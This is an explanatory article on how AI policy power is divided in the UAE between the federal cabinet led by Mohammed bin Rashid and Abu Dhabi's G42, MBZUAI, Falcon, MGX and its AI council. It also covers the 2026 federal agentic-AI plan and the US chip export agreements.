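# Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum's federal AI role and Abu Dhabi's G42, MBZUAI, Falcon and MGX

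## Who has the power to make AI policy in the UAE?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own hereditary ruler, government and budget. Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum is the UAE's Vice President and Prime Minister and the Ruler of Dubai. As Prime Minister, he chairs the federal cabinet, which sets AI policy for the ministries. The UAE's AI institutions that are best known abroad belong to another emirate, Abu Dhabi. They are G42, a group of AI and computing companies; the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI); the Falcon family of AI models; and MGX, an investment company. Abu Dhabi's ruler, Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is President of the UAE, and his brother Tahnoun bin Zayed chairs both G42 and MGX.

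"The UAE's AI policy" can therefore mean either the orders that the federal cabinet, led by Dubai's ruler, gives to ministries, or the decisions about money, research and computing that a council of the emirate of Abu Dhabi makes for itself. Most of this arrangement comes from the 1971 constitution, and the rest comes from custom and family ties.

### The federation and its two leading emirates

The Federal Supreme Council, which consists of the rulers of the seven emirates, is the country's highest authority. The Constitute Project's English text of the constitution, *United Arab Emirates 1971 (rev. 2009)*, gives each ruler one vote but requires five votes for a substantive decision, including those of both Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Each of those two emirates therefore has a veto that the other five lack.

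The Council elects a President and a Vice President from among the rulers for five-year terms. By custom, the presidency goes to Abu Dhabi and the premiership to Dubai, though no article of the constitution requires this. Every President since 1971 has been the Ruler of Abu Dhabi, and since 1979 the Ruler of Dubai has been Prime Minister. In a survey of the country's federalism, Simmons describes the constitution as a compromise between Sheikh Zayed of Abu Dhabi, who wanted a more centralised federation, and Sheikh Rashid of Dubai, who wanted the emirates to keep their autonomy. Zayed was the father of the present President, and Rashid was the father of the present Prime Minister.

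The Prime Minister ranks second in the federal government. The President appoints him with the Supreme Council's approval, appoints the ministers the Prime Minister proposes, and signs the laws. The Prime Minister runs cabinet meetings, follows up on the ministers' work, and breaks tied votes. He and his ministers are politically accountable to the President and the Supreme Council, and if he leaves office, the whole cabinet leaves too.

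Abu Dhabi and Dubai share the senior cabinet posts. Three of the President's brothers and two of the Prime Minister's sons are deputy prime ministers. The Abu Dhabi side holds the interior and foreign ministries, and the Dubai side defence and finance.

Official statements on AI follow this order of rank. In April 2026 Mohammed bin Rashid announced a plan to move half of federal sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human intervention. His statement, in the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, begins "Under the directives of President His Highness Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed". The phrase is a courtesy as well as a description of the chain of command, so its significance is hard to judge, and it doesn't show which of the two men had the idea.

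### Which powers are federal

Articles 120 and 121 of the constitution list the federation's powers, and all other powers stay with the emirates. AI is on neither list, so whether the federation or an emirate may decide a question about AI depends on what the AI is used for.

| Power | Subjects that matter for AI |
|---|---|
| The federation makes the law and carries it out | Foreign affairs, defence, security, telecommunications, education, public health, electricity |
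| The federation makes the law | Labour, banking, company law, intellectual property, free financial zones |
| Each emirate decides | Everything else, including its own departments, companies and investments |

On this reading, the federal government has authority over copyright in training data and AI treaties with other states, while each emirate decides whether to found an AI company or invest its savings in data centres.

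Emirates have more freedom in practice than the constitution suggests. Education and public health are both on its list of exclusive federal powers, yet Abu Dhabi has its own health department and founded MBZUAI under its own Law No. 25 of 2019, published in the Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2019). An emirate with money and a plan usually acts without waiting for a federal ministry. The Forum of Federations' *Federal Countries* calls the UAE "a decentralized federation in practice", which seems right.

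On paper, the cabinet could use federal legislation to regulate AI in Abu Dhabi. Federal law overrides emirate law under Article 151, and the emirates must take the measures needed to put it into effect, so a federal AI statute would bind G42 like any other company. But the cabinet cannot pass one alone. It drafts a bill and sends it to the Federal National Council, a forty-member assembly that can amend or reject the bill but cannot stop it if the President and the rulers want it. The bill then goes to the President, who forwards it to the Supreme Council, where Abu Dhabi has a veto, and it becomes law when the President signs. Urgent decrees between the Supreme Council's sessions also need the President's approval, and they lapse if the Supreme Council disapproves. The cabinet can issue regulations alone, but only to implement existing federal laws.

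Mohammed bin Rashid therefore cannot legally impose an AI rule on Abu Dhabi if its ruler opposes it. Dubai can likewise veto rules that Abu Dhabi wants to impose on it.

### Why Abu Dhabi has the money

Under Article 23, the natural resources and wealth of each emirate are the public property of that emirate. Nearly all of the country's oil lies in Abu Dhabi and therefore belongs to Abu Dhabi. The federal government has no claim on it. Federal revenue comes from federal taxes and fees, charges for services, income from federal property, and a share of revenue that the emirates contribute under the budget law. Dubai has little oil and earns its income mostly from trade, transport, property and finance.

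Abu Dhabi has saved its surplus in sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. They hold an estimated $1.8 trillion, according to a press report reposted by the blog rupertbumfrey (2026). The emirate's Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs oversees the main funds, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, Mubadala and L'imad, as well as the state oil company ADNOC, according to The Circuit's *L'Imad takes over ADQ in shake-up of Abu Dhabi wealth funds*.

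In January 2026 that council moved all of the fund ADQ into L'imad. ADQ had $263 billion in assets, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026). Abu Dhabi was deciding what to do with its own property, and the federal cabinet had no vote. Data centres and advanced chips cost tens of billions of dollars, and Abu Dhabi's is more or less the only government in the UAE that can afford to own them on that scale.

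### Mohammed bin Rashid's two offices

As Prime Minister, Mohammed bin Rashid can give orders to federal ministries and agencies and hold their heads to a deadline. In the April announcement, he warned ministers and directors general that their performance reviews would depend on how fast they adopted AI. As Ruler of Dubai, he gives orders to Dubai's departments by decree, without the cabinet.

Official documents distinguish Mohammed bin Rashid's federal role from his role as Ruler of Dubai. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues decree to restructure the Board of Trustees* (2025) records that he acted "in his capacity as Ruler of Dubai" when he rearranged the board of the Dubai Future Foundation, the emirate's body for new technology. But some officials hold posts in both governments. The foundation's managing director is Mohammad Al Gergawi, who as federal Minister of Cabinet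 Affairs also leads the taskforce for the agentic AI plan. His deputy there is Omar Al Olama, the federal Minister of State for AI.

Neither office gives Mohammed bin Rashid command of anything in Abu Dhabi. He cannot instruct G42 or choose what MGX buys. Tahnoun bin Zayed appointed MBZUAI's new board in February 2025, under the directives of Mohamed bin Zayed (MBZUAI, *Tahnoon bin Zayed issues resolution to reconstitute Board of Trustees*, 2025). Mohammed bin Rashid can still influence decisions there, perhaps considerably, by talking to Mohamed bin Zayed as a fellow ruler and bargaining with his veto in the Supreme Council.

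### The other decision-makers

**Mohamed bin Zayed** is the only person at the top of both the federal and Abu Dhabi governments. As President, he appoints the cabinet and signs federal law, and as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, he makes the emirate's laws. Federal ministers and the heads of Abu Dhabi's companies report to different bodies, and he is their only shared superior. mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE President attends artificial intelligence session alongside ministers, officials* (2025) describes a meeting he attended in November 2025 with Al Olama and the chief executives of MGX and G42.

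**Tahnoun bin Zayed**, Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi, has power over AI because of the number of posts he holds, though he has no ministry. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council* (2024) listed him as national security adviser, a federal post, and as chair of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and ADQ. He lost the ADQ chair with the merger of January 2026, though PropNewsTime, a property-news site, still described him as national security adviser in its report on the deal. In December 2025 he also sat on the council that oversees the emirate's funds, according to ADQ (2025). He can therefore set Abu Dhabi's AI policy, direct much of its funding and chair the companies that carry it out, while advising the President on the security questions AI raises.

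**Mansour bin Zayed**, another of the President's brothers, holds federal office as a Vice President, a Deputy Prime Minister and Chairman of the Presidential Court. (The constitution as revised in 2009 has a single Vice President, who must be a ruler, but Mansour is not a ruler and shares the title with Mohammed bin Rashid.) He chairs the ministerial council that sits below the cabinet and does much of its preparatory work. The UAE Cabinet's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Development Council reviews updates* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the council reviewed draft legislation and approved cabinet resolutions on subjects from tax to consumer goods. In April it became the Ministerial Council for AI and Development, and it now supervises the agentic AI plan, the Prime Minister's largest AI project. Mansour was still its chair in October, according to the newspaper Emarat Al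 Youm's *منصور بن زايد* (2026).

**Hamdan bin Mohammed**, Mohammed bin Rashid's son, is Crown Prince of Dubai and chairs the Dubai Future Foundation and Dubai's Executive Council, which runs the emirate's day-to-day government. He is also a federal Deputy Prime Minister and the Minister of Defence. In October 2026 he and Al Olama attended a meeting of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, the parent of the institute that makes Falcon. They saw a system there that uses agentic AI to support decisions in defence and crisis management, according to *حمدان بن محمد* (2026) in the Dubai daily Al Bayan.

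His counterpart in Abu Dhabi is Crown Prince **Khaled bin Mohamed**, the President's son. Khaled chairs the emirate's Executive Council and has also chaired L'imad since January 2026.

### Abu Dhabi's AI council

Abu Dhabi makes its own AI policy through the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC). Mohamed bin Zayed, the UAE president, created it by law on 22 January 2024 in his capacity as ruler of Abu Dhabi (Abu Dhabi Media Office, *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law*). The law made the council responsible for policies and strategies on research, infrastructure and investment in AI and advanced technology "in Abu Dhabi". The council is an emirate body with no authority over federal ministries or Dubai.

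Official descriptions of the council's role have since become broader. By February 2025 the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues a* credited it with "regulating" as well as developing policy. A state news agency report of October 2026, in Al Bayan's *بحضور خالد بن محمد بن زايد* (2026), called it the highest authority in Abu Dhabi for AI projects, investment and research. Press offices tend to exaggerate, and the council's legal mandate may not have changed, but its record supports the description. It announced the creation of MGX within two months of its founding, as the UAE Embassy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) noted. Its October 2026 agenda covered the AI campus that the UAE and the United States are developing in Abu Dhabi, open-source models, and the emirate's aim of having a fully AI-based government by 2027. The 2027 programme is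 for Abu Dhabi's own departments and runs alongside the federal one.

Tahnoun has chaired the council from the start, with Khaled as vice-chairman. The founding resolution named four other members:

- Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who also chairs MBZUAI's trustees
- Jassem Al Zaabi, chairman of the emirate's finance department and now chief executive of L'imad
- Faisal Al Bannai, the President's adviser on advanced technology and secretary-general of the Advanced Technology Research Council
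- Peng Xiao, chief executive of G42

Mohamed bin Zayed has reconstituted the council twice, each time as Ruler of Abu Dhabi. The first resolution dates from 12 February 2025, according to Akin's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025), and added Ahmed Al Mazrouei, Sultan Al Jaber and Mohamed Al Suwaidi. The second, which Sharjah 24 (2025) reported on 23 October 2025, made Al Mubarak secretary-general and raised the membership to eleven. Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council* (2025) identifies the new members as Humaid Abushibs, president of the UAE Accountability Authority, and Ahmed Al Kuttab, head of the Abu Dhabi department in charge of digital government. The same eleven attended the October 2026 meeting.

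Two of the eleven also sit in Mohammed bin Rashid's cabinet: Al Jaber as Minister of Industry and Advanced Technology, and Al Suwaidi as Minister of Investment. Al Suwaidi ran ADQ until January 2026, when he left to lead the Abu Dhabi investment manager Lunate, as The National's *Abu Dhabi to consolidate assets of ADQ under L'imad* (2026) reported. Article 62 of the constitution bars ministers from commercial or financial activity while in office. Read literally, it would leave little room for ministers to hold such posts, but the UAE announces these appointments openly, so the government evidently reads it differently. Mohammed bin Rashid, Hamdan and the federal AI minister, Al Olama, are not members of the council, which decides most of the country's large AI investments.

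The council also does little to separate those who make policy from those who profit by it. Its chairman also chairs G42, and G42's chief executive is a member. Decisions can reach the company quickly, but any rule that might restrain G42 would have to come from a council that includes the company's own leaders.

| Government | Head | Main AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Mohamed bin Zayed as President; Mohammed bin Rashid as Prime Minister | Federal Authority for AI and Data, a cabinet agency created in June 2026 under Omar Al Olama |
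| Dubai | Mohammed bin Rashid as Ruler | Dubai Future Foundation, under Hamdan bin Mohammed |
| Abu Dhabi | Mohamed bin Zayed as Ruler | AIATC, under Tahnoun bin Zayed |

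## What has Mohammed bin Rashid done through the federal cabinet and Dubai?

In 2026 Mohammed bin Rashid told every federal ministry to use AI, though he cannot give orders to Abu Dhabi's AI companies. His government's AI policy goes back to 2017, when it made Omar Al Olama Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, the first such post in the world, and launched the UAE Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2031. In 2020 it added the digital economy and remote work to Al Olama's portfolio. The telecommunications regulator, not Al Olama's office, was responsible for digital government.

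### The April target

Mohammed bin Rashid announced the 50% target for agentic AI on 23 April 2026, so the two-year deadline falls in April 2028. The Dubai Media Office described the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". He put it more bluntly in a post on X, quoted in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, writing that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". He would judge ministries on speed, how well they adopted AI and how far they mastered it in redesigning their work.

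Government statements in Al Bayan use a milder Arabic term for agentic AI, which translates as "assistant AI" and suggests a helper more than a decision-maker. The difference matters because the April announcement doesn't explain what a service must do to count towards the 50%.

### Who runs the project

Mohammed bin Rashid credits the President with directing the project, and Mansour bin Zayed oversees it through the Ministerial Council for AI and Development. The council reviews the policies, bills and strategies that federal bodies submit, makes recommendations to the cabinet and supervises AI projects across the federal government, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. A ministry's proposal therefore goes through Mansour, an Abu Dhabi sheikh, before it reaches the cabinet, which Mohammed bin Rashid chairs as well as ruling Dubai.

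Mohammad Al Gergawi leads the taskforce and chairs the project's executive committee. At a retreat for more than 400 officials in May, he divided the work into five tracks, which Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) sets out.

| Track | Leader | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Ohood Al Roumi, Minister of State for Government Development and the Future | Train 80,000 staff |
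| AI technology and data | Omar Al Olama | Approved systems, rules for adopting them, secure infrastructure |
| Internal operations | Maryam Al Hammadi, Secretary General of the cabinet | Move 50% of operations, including finance, procurement and audit |
| Strategy and governance | Huda Al Hashimi, Deputy Minister of Cabinet Affairs | Make complex decisions ten times as fast |
| Public services | Mohamed bin Taliah, Assistant Minister of Cabinet Affairs | Move 50% of services |

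Al Hashimi and bin Taliah work in Al Gergawi's ministry, and Al Hammadi runs the cabinet's secretariat, so most of the project is run from offices close to the Prime Minister. Despite his title, Al Olama leads only one track.

### Training, a new agency and an AI adviser

In May the cabinet ordered agentic AI training for 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits. It also told each minister or agency head to lead a team responsible for the change, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Al Gergawi puts the entire federal workforce at 80,000, so the programme is meant for everyone. The government will link it to promotions, appointments and performance reviews.

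The plan is for the trained staff to do the work of 800,000 people, a tenfold increase in productivity. In the same speech, Al Gergawi cited studies that found productivity gains of more than 40% in some sectors, far less than the plan requires.

The Federal Authority for AI and Data, which Mohammed bin Rashid created on 14 June with Al Olama at its head, absorbed three offices, according to Al Bayan:

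- the office of the Minister of State for AI
- the information and digital government division of the telecommunications regulator
- the UAE Data Office

The merger gave Al Olama responsibility for government data and digital systems as well as strategy. His authority proposes laws and policies, runs national data platforms, and sets standards that federal bodies must follow. It has less power over the emirates. Its remit includes aligning federal and local projects, but the announcement mentions compliance only for federal bodies.

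The merger may also create a conflict. The government set up the Data Office in 2021 to oversee the protection of personal data, but the office now belongs to an agency whose job is to get ministries to share data and build AI with it.

The cabinet has also brought AI into its own meetings. In June 2025 Mohammed bin Rashid said that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would be an advisory member of the cabinet, the ministerial council and the boards of federal bodies from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*. On 2 September 2026 the cabinet launched the Cabinet AI Adviser, which looks like a more developed version of that system.

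The adviser consists of 32 AI agents. Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد يوجه 3 رسائل رئيسية لفرق العمل* (2026) reports that the agents compare proposals with practice abroad, assess their financial, economic, social and environmental effects, and make recommendations. The system will also work with ministers around the clock to follow up on decisions.

At the same meeting, the cabinet adopted a procedure for issuing its decisions with the adviser's help. The report is vague about what changes. It describes the agents as making recommendations, so ministers presumably still decide. But ministers whose reviews depend on adopting AI may not reject them often.

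### The November strategy, FedAI and Mira

The cabinet approved a full strategy for the project on 25 November, seven months after announcing the target. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) gives the numbers:

- move 50% of government operations, services and procedures to models "supported by" agentic AI
- train 80,000 federal employees
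- run at least 90% of agentic AI models and systems within secure government infrastructure
- cut the time needed for government operations and for developing strategies by at least 50%
- improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%

Some of this is less ambitious than what Al Gergawi presented in May. Halving the time makes work twice as fast, whereas his strategy track was supposed to make complex decisions ten times as fast and improve their accuracy and quality by 100%. The two sets of targets don't cover quite the same work, so the government hasn't necessarily lowered its aims. "Supported by" could also mean that officials keep making the decisions. Neither announcement gives a starting point or a measure for the quality target, so it is hard to interpret.

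At the same meeting, the cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform for federal bodies to build and run AI agents. Ministries will be able to use its National AI Gateway to look up approved suppliers, available products and technical requirements, according to Al Bayan. FedAI will also use UAE-controlled infrastructure to host open models, which anyone can download and run. This would give officials a supervised alternative to the AI tools they find online. The cabinet also added a section on buying AI to the federal financial rules.

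Mira is an AI assistant through which citizens, residents and visitors will ask for government services in their own language. Al Bayan reports that the cabinet told all federal bodies to connect their services to Mira by cabinet-approved deadlines. The first services will cover residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare, and the government wants every service on Mira by the end of 2027, according to *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* (Saseendran, 2026).

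### What is running already

| Status in early December 2026 | Projects |
|---|---|
| Launched | About 140 AI assistants at the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs; four agents for procurement, tax audit, customer service and technical support; the Cabinet AI Adviser |
| Under way | Staff training; agent projects at about 50 federal bodies; FedAI |
| Announced | Mira from March 2027; all services on Mira by the end of 2027; the 50% target by April 2028 |

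The four agents that the government launched in May mostly help officials. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes a procurement agent that supports purchasing teams, a tax agent that checks data and speeds up reviews, and a customer service agent that finds information for human staff. The fourth, a technical agent, manages IT services and helps engineers fix faults. The article doesn't describe any of the agents approving or refusing applications.

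In June, about 50 federal bodies began a three-month phase to choose and launch their own AI agents, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government*. Officials plan to convert 75% of the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs' operations and specialised services to agentic AI, Virgin Radio Dubai reports. In August, more than 100 officials started work on using AI in policymaking and forecasting, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project*.

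These announcements give the numbers of agents, employees and participating bodies, but not the share of services converted so far. Government bodies offered 1,633 digital services in 2025 and completed more than 308 million digital transactions, according to figures the cabinet reviewed in September, so four agents and one ministry's assistants are a small start.

### How one service would pass through the system

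Passport renewal is among the first services due on Mira, and it shows how the parts fit together.

1. The President's directive led to Mohammed bin Rashid's April announcement of the 50% target.
2. The cabinet approved a policy in April for collecting people's data once and sharing it between agencies. In May it approved a first list of services to convert, with a category for citizens' services, where passport renewal would presumably belong. In November it ordered federal bodies to connect their services to Mira.
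3. Mansour's council reviewed the project in September and cleared the services that ministries had submitted to move into implementation, according to Middle East AI News.
4. The Federal Authority for Identity, Citizenship, Customs and Port Security, which issues passports, has to redesign the renewal. Bin Taliah's track guides the work on services, and Al Olama's authority sets the data and AI standards.
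5. The passport agency can build and run the necessary AI agents on FedAI.
6. It can choose technology from FedAI's approved suppliers. The government has not named a supplier for passport renewal in its announcements, or for Mira itself.

A citizen who needs a new passport would tell Mira. Mira would then find the information government bodies already hold, prepare the documents and process the request. The announcements don't specify whether an official or an agent would give final approval.

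### The 17 FedAI partners

Two days after the cabinet approved FedAI, Hamdan bin Mohammed attended the announcement of its first 17 partners. He said the aim was to make AI part of everyday government work (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). Al Bayan lists all 17 partners.

| Owner or type | Partners |
|---|---|
| G42 group, Abu Dhabi | G42, Inception42, Presight, Core42 |
| Federal government as largest shareholder | Etisalat, du |
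| Government of Dubai | Moro Hub |
| Foreign companies | Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle, IBM, Cohere |
| Other firms | Saal, Open Innovation, Arabic.AI, EDC |

The Emirates Investment Authority, the federal government's sovereign wealth fund, holds 60% of Etisalat's parent company and about half of du. Moro Hub belongs to the digital arm of the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority, which the Dubai government controls. Saal is an Abu Dhabi company, and Arabic.AI grew out of the translation firm Tarjama. The announcement doesn't name the owners of Saal, Arabic.AI, Open Innovation or EDC.

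G42 and its companies fill four of the 17 places, more than any other group. They sell computing, data analysis and AI applications, so a ministry could buy most of what it needs from G42, which Tahnoun bin Zayed chairs. But it would have other options, because the two telecoms companies and Moro Hub also have data centres, and several of the American partners are among the world's largest cloud providers. The federal government seems to want Abu Dhabi's technology without depending on it alone.

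The list gives no contract values or shares of work, so it doesn't show how much any partner will sell. A place on it looks more like permission to compete for contracts than an order. One large contract for Core42 could matter more than all the other places together, or G42 could win very little. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes Falcon, isn't on the list, but FedAI could still host Falcon as an open model.

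The federal government's reliance on Abu Dhabi is clearer in training. Zawya reports that Al Roumi signed an agreement with MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, for the university to help train the federal workforce, in a programme that covers all 80,000 employees. The federal government therefore relies on a university founded by Abu Dhabi to teach its staff skills it needs to meet its own target.

Presight also told The National (2026) that it processes two million decisions a day within the UAE government. The report doesn't separate federal work from Abu Dhabi's or explain what counts as a decision, so the figure is little help in judging how much the cabinet depends on Presight.

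### Dubai's own programmes

Hamdan leads the AI work of his father's Dubai government. In April 2024 he launched the Dubai Universal Blueprint for AI, which called for a chief AI officer in every Dubai government body, and he approved the first 22 that June. The blueprint also includes a licence for AI companies, land for data centres and AI in schools. Hamdan had launched the Dubai Centre for AI in 2023. It works under the Dubai Future Foundation, helps departments test AI tools and trains their staff.

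Dubai's DubaiNow app offers more than 380 services, while Abu Dhabi's TAMM offers more than 1,200, according to a caption in *Mira is a milestone* (Bin Bishr, 2026). The comparison is rough at best because the two emirates may count services differently and many of the services may not use AI.

Dubai emphasises private business more than the federal project does. In May 2026 Hamdan announced programmes to train companies in agentic AI. Raymond Khoury of the consultancy Arthur D Little told The National that Dubai was using its business chambers to help firms adopt the technology.

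### Should agents make decisions about people?

Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, called the April plan "reckless" in the Taipei Times (2026). They pointed to earlier automated systems in the Netherlands, where one wrongly accused about 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, and in Australia, where the Robodebt scheme pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for A$1.7 billion in supposed debts. A Royal Commission later found Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". They noted that each scandal involved a single system in one agency, while the UAE wants agents in half of its government services.

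Ramos and Stojmenova Duh fear that an agent could harm thousands of people before anyone notices, and that a long chain of automated steps would hide the cause. People would then have to prove their innocence to the state, which is hardest for those with little money, time or knowledge of the language.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh's argument applies better to what the Prime Minister has said than to the agents his government has launched. The Dutch and Australian systems demanded money from people, whereas the UAE's first four agents support officials. They also criticise the government for judging ministries by speed, although Mohammed bin Rashid's list included the quality of implementation. They have a point about priorities, since none of the November targets concerns appeals, complaints or wrongful refusals.

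Participants at a closed-door roundtable held by the think tank ORF Middle East proposed a more gradual approach, starting with routine services such as parking and licence renewals and keeping people in charge of decisions on immigration, healthcare and welfare. The resulting recommendations also call for strong human oversight of taxation. Participants also wanted legislation before large-scale use, a way to appeal decisions to a person, and "kill switches" to stop an agent that goes wrong.

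The UAE is moving faster than that. It already has an AI agent for tax audits, and Mira's first services include residency and healthcare. Renewing a residence permit is usually routine. But most of the country's residents are foreigners, and a wrongful refusal could leave a foreign worker without legal status.

Others worry about whether ministries will follow their own rules. Aben Pagar of the consultancy Konexo said in Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* that many Gulf governments have good AI rules on paper but are still working out how to apply them day to day. He wants a named owner for each AI system. The cabinet has partly done this by making ministers lead the project in their own ministries, but a minister cannot watch every agent. An analyst at the research firm IDC told Computer Weekly that bias is a particular danger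 in a population with so many languages and cultures, and that governments should keep auditing models after launch.

The government says people will stay in control. The UAE government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) describes a guide under which agents carry out authorised actions, protect privacy and provide human support "when needed". In October, Al Olama described an "agent control tower" for monitoring AI decisions, according to Sky News Arabia. Monitoring could catch the mass errors that Ramos and Stojmenova Duh fear, but it wouldn't by itself give anyone a way to contest a decision.

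The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) reports that officials will keep responsibility for consequential decisions, but it quotes no official saying so. That would be a sensible rule, but it is hard to reconcile with the Prime Minister's promise of AI that "decides".

The government has gone furthest toward regulating AI in healthcare. In May the cabinet approved the drafting of a federal law for the sector, which is to cover licensing, safety standards, legal liability and patients' rights. A similar law for residency, tax and welfare would answer much of the criticism, especially if it came before AI agents start refusing applications.

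## What does Abu Dhabi own and build, and how does it get American chips?

Federal ministries will need a lot of computing power to run AI agents, and Abu Dhabi is building the country's largest supply of it. The emirate also trains researchers, makes its own AI models and invests in some of the world's leading AI companies. But it needs advanced chips from American companies, above all Nvidia, and the US government decides who in the UAE may import them. To keep buying, Abu Dhabi's leaders have given up Chinese equipment, promised to invest in American data centres and agreed to monitoring. G42's current permission to import chips expires on 6 April 2027.

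### Who owns what

| Institution | Ownership | Leaders | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Controlled by Tahnoun bin Zayed, with Emirati and American investors | Tahnoun, chair; Peng Xiao, chief executive | Data centres, computing, AI applications |
| Core42 | G42 | Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive | Cloud and computing services |
| MBZUAI | Emirate of Abu Dhabi | Khaldoon Al Mubarak, chair; Eric Xing, president | Training, research, K2 models |
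| Technology Innovation Institute | Emirate of Abu Dhabi | Faisal Al Bannai, secretary-general of its parent council | Applied research, Falcon models |
| MGX | Founded by Mubadala and G42 | Tahnoun, chair | Investment |

Tahnoun controls G42, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Its investors include Mubadala, Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. G42's Khazna subsidiary builds the data centres, and Core42 sells computing.

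Peng Xiao wants to sell more of these services abroad. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reports that in October 2026 he presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE. That month G42 also signed memoranda of understanding with AMI Labs, AI researcher Yann LeCun's company, according to TradeArabia's *G42 and Yann LeCun's AMI Labs sign MoUs* (2026). In July G42 had joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia started. *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) quotes Peng Xiao calling advanced open models "essential".

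The emirate's open models come mostly from its public research bodies. In January 2026 MBZUAI released K2 Think V2, a model for problems that take many steps of reasoning, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The same month the Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon H1R, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer. Both models are open, so users can run them without G42's data centres, but MBZUAI and the institute need advanced chips to train their successors.

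MGX gives Abu Dhabi a share in AI models made by others. Abu Dhabi conceived the company in 2023, soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and MGX is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). It closed its first fund on 1 July 2026 at $49 billion, $4 billion above its target. Tolomia (2026) reports that some of that money came from North America, Asia and Europe, so the fund doesn't rely only on Abu Dhabi's oil savings.

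The fund has invested in 14 companies, including OpenAI, SpaceX, TikTok and Binance, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*. In May it took part in a $65 billion funding round for Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. MGX is also building a large AI campus in France with Nvidia, according to Nagraj's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026).

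Khazna is also among the 14, so MGX has invested in both OpenAI and the company building its data centre in Abu Dhabi. Abu Dhabi profits from both investments if demand for AI keeps growing, but it could lose money on both if OpenAI ran into trouble.

### Abu Dhabi's own AI government

Abu Dhabi also uses AI in its own public services. Its digital strategy for 2025 to 2027 has a budget of AED 13 billion (about $3.5 billion) and aims to create an "AI-native" government, with services and office work designed around AI from the start. The emirate plans to automate all government processes and introduce more than 200 AI tools. OpenAI is a partner in this work as well as in the data centres.

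Abu Dhabi's target is its whole government by 2027, which is more ambitious than the federal target of 50%. It has some advantages, since it pays from its own budget and the head of its digital government department sits on AIATC with G42's chief executive.

### How G42 gave up Huawei

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. A year later it extended the rules to countries including the UAE, because officials feared that Chinese buyers would get the chips through intermediaries, according to Fortune (2025). G42 was an obvious concern because the Chinese company Huawei had supplied servers and other equipment for its data centres. In December 2023 Peng Xiao said G42 would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware, Fortune (2023) reported.

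Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and moved work onto Microsoft's cloud. According to TNW, Microsoft said that a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments backed the deal, and it gained the right to audit how G42 used Microsoft's technology. Some Pentagon officials still doubted that G42 would break with China completely.

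### The 2025 agreement and the first chips

The next deal was between governments. On 15 May 2025, during Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, he and Mohamed bin Zayed attended the unveiling of a campus for AI data centres with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a new framework, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. It also states that G42 will build the campus and that the computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, which must check who their customers are.

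The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. In return, it could reportedly import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going directly to G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

That May, the New York Times reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had worked with G42 and Emirati officials on the agreement. Although the agreement was in the UAE's name, Tahnoun spoke for the Emirati side in the American announcement as chairman of AIATC, an Abu Dhabi council.

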